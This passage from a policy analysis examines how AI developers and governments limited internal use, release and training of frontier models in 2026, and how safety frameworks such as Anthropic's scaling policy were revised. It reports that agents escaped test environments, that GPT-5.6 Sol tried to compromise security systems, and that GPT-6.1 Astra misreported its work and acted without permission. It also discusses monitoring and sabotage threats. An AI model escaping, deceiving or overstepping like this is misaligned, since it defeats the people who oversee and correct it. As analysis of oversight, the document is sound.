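| Building the successor | The model designs experiments, writes training code or scores another model's answers | Slower progress than rivals that allow it |

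Hastings-Woodhouse would hold reviews before and after pretraining, before internal use, and each time access widens. In her plan for a government-run project, the board could refuse to extend a system's permissions. It would also limit the authority of AI systems in research, and oversight would tighten as those systems sped up the research. She starts the reviews early because someone could steal or misuse a model during internal use, and a sufficiently powerful one might escape human control before its training finished.

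Refusing to use a new model internally is easier than cancelling a chip order, and an engineer can revoke access quickly. The model's work is harder to undo. If it has written training code or generated data for its successor, that material stays in use after the company switches the model off, and someone would have to search it for mistakes or sabotage.

### What companies did in 2026

The clearest example in a 2026 system card is Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in February. Anthropic waited for the result before letting staff use the model widely. But a day is a short time to find out whether a model behaves well only when there are signs that people are watching, and Anthropic was reviewing its own model.

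Anthropic has since held back another model for longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed full internal deployment of an unnamed frontier model. The word "full" suggests that some staff already had access.

OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra because the model might warrant a Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced a pause in all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The controls included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Work that already met them could continue.

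OpenAI also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and testing. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the main reinforcement learning runs, leaving some other tool use unmonitored.

These limits had a better trigger than most of the year's pauses because OpenAI acted on test results, before Astra had caused any known incident. Axios reported that OpenAI's safety policy also required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. But the company had other reasons to be careful, since its agents had escaped from test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, according to *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026).

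OpenAI set no minimum waiting time. By September 1 it had rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never tried to compromise the surrounding security systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 percent of tests. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the tests and decided what followed from them. Its September security incident came less than three weeks after September 1.

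### Fourteen days and nine months

Under Anthropic's new rule, staff must wait a fixed 14 days before using a new model for research on making later models more capable. They can use it for other work in the meantime. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait than his company has adopted. Häggström quotes Amodei's proposal for an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The Straits Times sees the gap between his recommendation and his company's practice as a sign of commercial pressure. Häggström complains that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same.

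AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer delay. Companies could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only some months after it finished training, and the group's best guess is nine. The government would impose this delay on all leading US developers. The group calls its proposals tentative and spent less than a week on them.

The 14-day rule is meant to stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Amodei's larger aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement. Two weeks gives testers some time to discover that a model is untrustworthy before it works on the next one, and is much longer than the one day Anthropic allowed in February.

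The rule probably slows research by only a few days per model, because researchers can carry on with older models. METR's central estimate gives a rough upper limit. If Anthropic is working at twice its earlier pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, losing all of that help for 14 days would set it back by a little under six days. Losing only the newest model would presumably cause a shorter delay. Häggström instead assumes that all progress stops during each wait. If six more generations of models remained before Anthropic lost the ability to stop them, the rule would delay that loss by 84 days. He thinks six may be far too many.

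The nine-month delay is meant to slow self-improvement. It would also postpone the point when models doing AI research become capable enough to sabotage that research or choose their successors' goals. The public would probably be able to use a model before the company could use it for AI research, which would give society more time to react.

A nine-month rule would be quite different from present practice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, but under the rule its researchers might have had to wait until March 2027 to use it in building new models. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview nine weeks before Fable 5. If new models kept arriving at that rate, the rule would leave researchers working with AI about four generations old.

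Both delays slow a company more as AI gets better at research. If a new model made research ten times faster, 14 days without it would set a company back almost 13 days. AI Futures Project argues that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the nine-month rule, since they should expect it to change little. That is a good argument for a sceptical legislator, but it would be less persuasive to Anthropic, which may already be getting much of its speed from AI.

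A fixed delay has the advantage of needing little measurement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, which would make a capability limit difficult to enforce. Anthropic's rule doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because someone at the company must decide whether a model advances the frontier.

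A fixed delay applies whether or not a model is dangerous. AI Futures Project would prefer to have outside assessors estimate the risk at each company and let safer work go faster. It concedes that this would take longer to prepare and would depend on assessors who could resist pressure from the companies.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is the most direct law on internal use. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company.

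The developer must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. The public report on each model isn't due until release.

At the current pace of development, a quarterly summary could reach the state when the next model is almost finished. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, and its successor was on the market 15 weeks later.

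The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. Its introductory text exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model used only for AI research might qualify, though a regulator could argue that the research is essential to the resulting products.

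Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess serious risks during a model's development as well as after its release. They plan lighter evaluations at trigger points, which can include a change in who has access to the model or in what it can do. They also promise to go ahead with developing or using a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable. They send the full report on the model to the EU's AI Office around the time of release.

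Neither California nor the EU requires permission for internal use or publication of the date on which it begins.

### How limits on internal use fail

Access can widen in steps so small that no one thinks of them as decisions. Suppose 20 testers get a new model on Monday. Their teams ask for it a week later, an engineer connects it to the company's code, and by the end of the month it is fixing bugs in the software that trains the next model. People approved each request without considering whether the model should help build its successor. Control can also lapse without anyone requesting access. According to thezvi's list of its contents, Anthropic's August risk report has a section on unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

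An exception for testing also weakens a ban on using a new model for AI research, because evaluators have to let the model do some of that research to learn whether it can. Tests can be riskier than ordinary use, too. Constantin notes that OpenAI's agents escaped during evaluations for which the company had deliberately lowered the safeguards.

Exceptions for safety work are just as difficult, because AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities. A tool that helps one team find deception in a model might help another team train a better model. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Without exemptions, the delay would hold up some of the work it was meant to make time for.

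The starting date is also uncertain. Anthropic's 14 days run from the end of training, but its staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview before then. Amodei's wording is unclear about whether they could use such a version for capabilities research during training. If they could, the model might already have done much of its work on the next model before the wait began.

Outsiders find out about any of this only if the company lets them. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in the private version that it might plausibly have exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic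 risk from the models of July 15 was low. But the public learned in November that the review also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Companies could remove much of the uncertainty by logging the date each time they widen access to a new model. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could check this log against the companies' computer records without revealing anything about how the models work. Neither company appears to have announced such a log.

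## Releasing a model and taking it back

A company knows more about a model when deciding whether to release it than at any earlier stage, because it has test results and its staff have usually worked with the model for weeks. No customer depends on the model yet, so withholding it is less disruptive than withdrawing it later. In 2026, companies and the US government both said no to releases at this stage.

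### The options

A developer with a finished model has to choose how much of it, if any, to give outsiders.

| Choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Anyone, through the developer's servers | Access | GPT-4o (2024) |
| General release with risky requests blocked | Anyone, but not for every purpose | Access, and the choice of what to block | Claude Fable 5 (2026) |
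| Limited access | Chosen partners | Access | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
| Published weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Nothing | GPT-2 (2019) |
| No release | The developer's staff | Nothing to undo | GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) |

Nearly every commercial model refuses some requests, so almost no general release is completely unrestricted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes the usual tools for restricting use, including classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), identity checks, and different levels of access for different users.

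A company can use classifiers to block requests, which lets it sell a model whose full abilities it considers too dangerous to sell. The safety of the release then depends on how well the classifiers work, which becomes important in the events of November 2026.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4o

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. It declined to publish the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. Instead it published a small version with about 124 million weights, then a larger one in May. The essay *Staged release* quotes OpenAI's account of the last two steps, a version with 774 million weights in August and the full version with 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI used the interval to study misuse, including how well people and software could recognize GPT-2's writing.

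OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and many researchers thought the caution had been excessive. Withholding the full model had also stopped working in August, when two recent computer-science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of it, made with about $50,000 worth of computing time. Copying a leading model in 2026 costs far more, but several companies can afford it.

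GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a standard example of a rushed launch. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to finish their tests in a single week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it hadn't cut corners. No catastrophe followed, but if the *Post*'s account is right, the safety review was probably nominal, because it is hard to see what test result would have changed the launch date.

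### What companies held back in 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview from April until June, when it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. In October, Amodei discussed the delay while answering a long public criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he said Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February and had kept it from the public for about four months, until its cybersecurity safeguards were ready. He argued that the wait gave businesses time to prepare for AI that is very good at hacking.

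AI Futures Project tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. It doesn't believe the model posed a significant risk of global catastrophe, and it guesses that sharing a model only with selected partners loses most of the benefits of a public release. The two positions are about different harms. A few months' warning is valuable to a bank that has to patch its software, even if nobody would have used the model to cause a global catastrophe.

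The refusal in September went further. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was worse than its immediate predecessor in ways that worried OpenAI's researchers. It was more deceptive, sometimes misreporting what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

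OpenAI announced on September 28 that it would not release the model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls this a delay, while Zeff writes that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of later models instead. Zeff's version fits the fact that Epoch AI published tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after the announcement.

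This is probably the best example so far of a company refusing a release. OpenAI's researchers raised their concerns before any customer had the model, and the company gave up a launch that was weeks away. The decision also passes the check for false caution, since OpenAI turned down a more capable model because of its safety results. The commercial loss may have been smaller than it looks, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work.

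Outside scientists mostly welcomed the decision but disliked depending on the company to make it. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, who wanted independent oversight of such choices and a way to find out how the company had made them. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate selling it. He also said OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

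### What Anthropic paused in November

News reports of Amodei's November 30 essay differ on what Anthropic had stopped. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, opens with a pause on release but then describes a delay in training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, leads with the training delay and mentions the paused launches only briefly. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, leads with the paused launches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, merges the training delay with the paused launches, so that a single model seems to be waiting six weeks for its release.

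Johnson also quotes the relevant passage, which settles the matter. Amodei describes three separate decisions:

- Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January.
- It "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which pushed back some launches.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

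The six weeks apply only to pretraining. The pause on releases has a condition for ending but no date, and Amodei doesn't say when it began or which launches it affected. Anthropic's newest public models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9, according to Rojas. The pause therefore either started after that date or didn't cover those models.

Anthropic found that its classifiers "were not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models needed. Tying release to this standard is sensible, because the classifiers make it possible to sell such a model to everyone. But Anthropic hasn't published the standard, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether the classifiers met it or the company decided not to wait any longer.

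### The government's turn

An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Government experts could use the time to look for dangerous abilities. This access doesn't give the government authority to stop a release, so an agency that finds something alarming can only ask the company to wait.

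On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Fable 5, according to AI Futures Project, and the other was presumably Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Anthropic restored both models on July 1, after 19 days.

Export controls exist to keep goods and technology from foreign buyers, so they are an odd tool for taking a product off the market at home. They can also restrict who inside a company may use its technology, because US rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. This may be why AI Futures Project thinks the controls on Fable could have delayed internal use as well, though it says they did not delay development.

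OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. There was no formal order, but OpenAI presumably knew what had happened to Anthropic.

In October 2026 the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system. If the government can pull a model days after its launch, a prudent company will check whether the government objects before launching, and will probably wait if it does.

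The executive order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. No law requires a developer to submit a model or wait for approval, and a company that ignored the framework would not violate the order. Each time the government wanted to stop a release, it would have to find some other legal power, and a court might not accept that power as a valid basis.

Lawfare's description seems closer to how companies now have to behave, but the arrangement lacks much of what makes a licensing system predictable. An aircraft manufacturer knows which tests its plane must pass and can appeal a rejection. The administration was still refusing to release information about its AI framework in early November, according to The Information. A developer can't design a model to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials based their decisions to stop and then restore Fable on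 how dangerous it was.

Even so, in the Commerce episode someone outside the company succeeded in getting a leading model taken off the market, which most decision points do not allow. The order did relatively little damage because it came so early. Customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5, and Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter. The same order against a model that thousands of businesses had used for a year would have met far more resistance.

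### Bills that would let the government block a model

On September 29, the day after OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have required government review of advanced models. Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed OpenAI's decision but wrote that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". He had asked the company to reconsider releasing the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but a single senator evidently has no authority to stop a release, and he was still waiting for answers to his questions.

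Anthropic has asked for the government to have the power to block or reverse a model's release, though it has described this power in different ways. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced models to airplanes and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could use its power if the tests showed unacceptable risks. Amodei wanted the power limited to those four risks and protected against political favoritism.

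Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for authority "with teeth" to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, was much more cautious. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Calvin and other critics objected that this set a very high bar and that the bill would override stricter state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

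A good argument for involving a court is that an administration that can remove a product on its own authority can use that power against a company it dislikes. Amodei had worried about favoritism from the start. A judge doesn't answer to the White House and has to give reasons. Judges can also act within days when they think a case is urgent, so a court need not be too slow.

The word "imminent" is harder to defend. Suppose a government laboratory found that a new model could guide an amateur through most of the steps of making a biological weapon. The risk would be serious, but the company's lawyers would point out that no particular attack was imminent. A court would also depend heavily on evidence from the company. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was deceptive and overstepped its permissions, but there was no suggestion that disaster was close, so the draft would probably not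 have covered it.

In his November essay, Amodei goes further and calls for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, as Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press reports. Johnson reports that Amodei also suggested a federal AI center could decide when a pause was warranted. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points.

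The next draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists take to Congress will be better evidence than an essay of what kind of halt the company is prepared to accept, because a bill commits it to more.

### Switching a model off

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. OpenAI did something close to this when it rolled back a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. It released the update on April 25, 2025, and began restoring the previous version three days later. The rollback took about 24 hours, twice the limit in the Future of Life Institute's survey question about emergency rollbacks. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because other tests, including trials with users, looked good. It later called this the wrong decision.

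That withdrawal was easy because users got back a version they had been using three days earlier. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, many users complained bitterly, including some who had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and didn't retire it from the chatbot until February 2026.

OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o for commercial reasons and would presumably have held firm if the model had been helping people build weapons. But users protested even though they had a newer and more capable replacement. Users of a dangerous model might have no replacement, and most would never have seen it do anything wrong.

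Withdrawing a model also disrupts business customers, who build software around a particular model and have to test it again when the model changes. Anthropic normally gives them at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. An emergency withdrawal would come without notice, so it could harm hospitals or banks that depend on the model. A company can reduce the disruption by sending requests to an older model or blocking only the dangerous uses, and it can rehearse both. It would still lose revenue that its computing contracts depend on.

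Nobody can switch off a model whose weights are public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted them on an internet forum, where anyone could download them. Meta sent legal notices asking websites to remove copies, but this had little effect on people who had already saved one. The incident shows that limiting access gives a developer much less control when partners receive the weights than when they use the model on the developer's servers.

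A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up control over its safeguards. Simon Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one graphics processor and a budget of less than $200. A developer that finds a serious flaw after publication can offer a safer version, but the people it most needs to reach will keep the old one.

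Open weights let outside researchers study a model closely, and users don't have to depend on a company that might raise prices or cut them off. Nobody can take the weights back after release, so both these benefits and any harm last.

### Does stopping a release stop scaling?

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview throughout the time it was withheld from the public, and by June the company was selling a slightly better model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and had a successor ready within weeks. There is little visible sign that withholding these models slowed either company's development of more capable ones.

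AI Futures Project argues that refusing to release a model can backfire. If a company withholds new models but keeps training and using them, the gap widens between what it has and what everyone else has seen. Legislators and the public then have less time to understand what AI can do, outside safety researchers work with older models, and a few people control the most powerful ones. The group tentatively advises companies to delay public release only if they also slow training and internal use.

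The group acknowledges that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that biological weapons may be a special case because they are easier to make than to defend against. It finds the medium-term effect unclear, because a long delay could end with a sudden jump in what the public can use, leaving defenders less prepared than a series of small steps would. It also concedes that delaying release might make it politically easier to delay the earlier stages.

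Releasing a model can accelerate scaling elsewhere, because competitors can use it in their own research or train their models on its answers. AI Futures Project thinks this is plausibly the biggest drawback of a release. Z.AI was delayed partly because US companies got better at preventing such copying, which suggests that the effect is real. A leading company that withholds a model therefore slows its competitors more than itself. This is useful if the company wants to stay ahead, but it does little for someone who wants everyone to slow down.

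Releases also affect scaling through money, because new models bring in the revenue that pays for the next round of chips. A pause of a few weeks wouldn't threaten that revenue, but if a government blocked all of one company's new releases for a year, the company would probably lose enough customers that it had to train less.

Anthropic's decisions in November come closest to what AI Futures Project recommends, because it delayed pretraining and restricted one model's internal use as well as pausing releases. Rojas notes that it did not stop smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time. Internal research is evidently valuable, since Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model the day before his essay appeared, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

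The same problem affects laws that apply mainly at release, including parts of those in California and the EU. AI Futures Project worries that these laws could delay public access without restricting internal work. It has the same concern about liability, since a model used only inside a company seldom injures anyone outside it. Amodei's proposed law would apply earlier, requiring companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. An assessment wouldn't stop anything by itself, but it would give a government with the power to block training a reason to do so before the model was finished.

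## Written promises to stop and how they changed

Leading developers wrote safety duties for themselves well before Amodei asked for a law. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the developer must have before going further. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research organization.

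Most of a company's framework describes tests and safeguards, so a reader has to search it for a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which the company will halt training or release. The details to look for are the capability that triggers the rule, who measures it, what must halt, and what ends the halt. The condition for ending a halt is the easiest to overlook. If work can resume as soon as the company considers its own safeguards good enough, a rule that looks strict may delay work by only a few weeks. A framework may also have a competitor clause, which lets the company relax a requirement if its rivals don't meet it.

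### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a set of capabilities with a set of safeguards. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. A catastrophe meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

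The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. Staff would test models for the next danger level every three months and each time a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. They designed the tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times its current effective compute to reach that level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

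If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, staff had to pause training and analyse the danger. If the model was close to the next level, they could not resume until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, they had to lock down the weights immediately, and executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It dropped that promise from the 2026 version, and in the same year it disclosed some $900 billion in computing commitments.

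The exception for competitors was narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. But it wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

On paper, Anthropic's policy was a stopping rule, and it was more precise than anything else in the industry at the time. Its main weakness was that Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the company's board could change the policy after consulting its trust.

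The first big change came in October 2024, when Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards (Williams and Freund). It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In its public record of these revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest round of tests had run three days late and says that the longer interval would avoid rushed work.

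### What replaced the promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy completely. The table compares the first version with version 3.0.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A test shows that a model is close to the next safety level | Anthropic judges that a model has crossed one of four capability thresholds |
| Who measures | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases |
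| What must halt | Training, release or both | Nothing, unless one of two conditions about rivals applies |
| What ends the halt | The next level's safeguards are in place | A strong argument that the risk is contained, matching rivals' safety, or losing the lead |
| Effect of careless rivals | None, outside an extreme emergency | They remove the duty to delay |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has since removed that language, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

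Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against theft of its model weights. Protection that could stop a foreign government from stealing them is now only a recommendation for the industry. The old policy reserved that protection for a higher safety level.

Appendix A lists what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that strong argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as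 they are. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

The appendix does not cover the case that seems most likely, in which several companies are a few months apart and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic has no duty to delay. This omission may matter soon, because METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that a highly capable model is no longer far off.

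Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and risk reports every three to six months. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and in them the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times that spring. In April it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. This did not restore any promise to stop, because every company already has that freedom. Later that month it gave its trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In May it changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

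### Whether Anthropic broke its word

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argues that the old thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't use those tests to show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

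Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous levels, but federal action had been slow. Some of the safeguards it had sketched for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. The research organization RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that if it stopped to wait for government action or these safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

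Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it, which Williams and Freund summarize. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a positive case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, but a critic could fairly say that the company removed the threshold just as a model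 was reaching it.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, or of having made one that sounded firmer than it was. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company's other commitments as a result. Anthropic had encouraged people to take the promise seriously. It called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy when describing it to the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

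Anthropic's defenders can cite the competitor clause to argue that the promise was always conditional, which is fairly convincing for the October 2024 version. It is a poor answer to anyone who relied on the 2023 text, which allowed an exception for a rogue state but expressly ruled out other companies' actions as an excuse.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive as they studied it. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny that a candid risk report won't. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody will keep. They like the risk reports, especially the coverage of internal models, though they note that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work. They wanted more promises that don't depend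 on rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety work. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return.

The preference for honesty is reasonable, but Anthropic had other choices. It could have made a smaller promise that it was sure it could keep, such as a two-month pause whenever a model crossed a threshold without the right safeguards. Its later behaviour suggests it could have kept such a promise.

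### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to stop developing a model if that risk was "critical".

OpenAI abandoned that ceiling in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its rules, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

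OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The framework explicitly requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the Critical threshold for hacking as extremely high and calls it very unclear how much assurance would be enough at the High level. OpenAI had a model at the higher level within about 16 months.

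Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" and calls for testing whether models are approaching them. In the first version, the company planned to pause development or release if a model neared one of these levels before the safeguards were ready, but it could also respond by adding other precautions, such as more precise tests. In February 2025, it recast its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

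Google thus made much the same move as Anthropic a year earlier. Google attracted far less criticism, presumably because it had never promised to pause as plainly as Anthropic had.

### Astra's passage through the framework

OpenAI's Astra was the first model to test the rule for the Critical level. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

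OpenAI restricted its internal work on Astra on August 7, 2026, because it could not rule out this level. Eleven days later, it disclosed that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the text dated back to 2023, and models were now reaching levels that OpenAI had only imagined when writing it.

It was also unclear who was responsible for the measurements. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

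On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had a perfect score on a standard test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by outside or in-house experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

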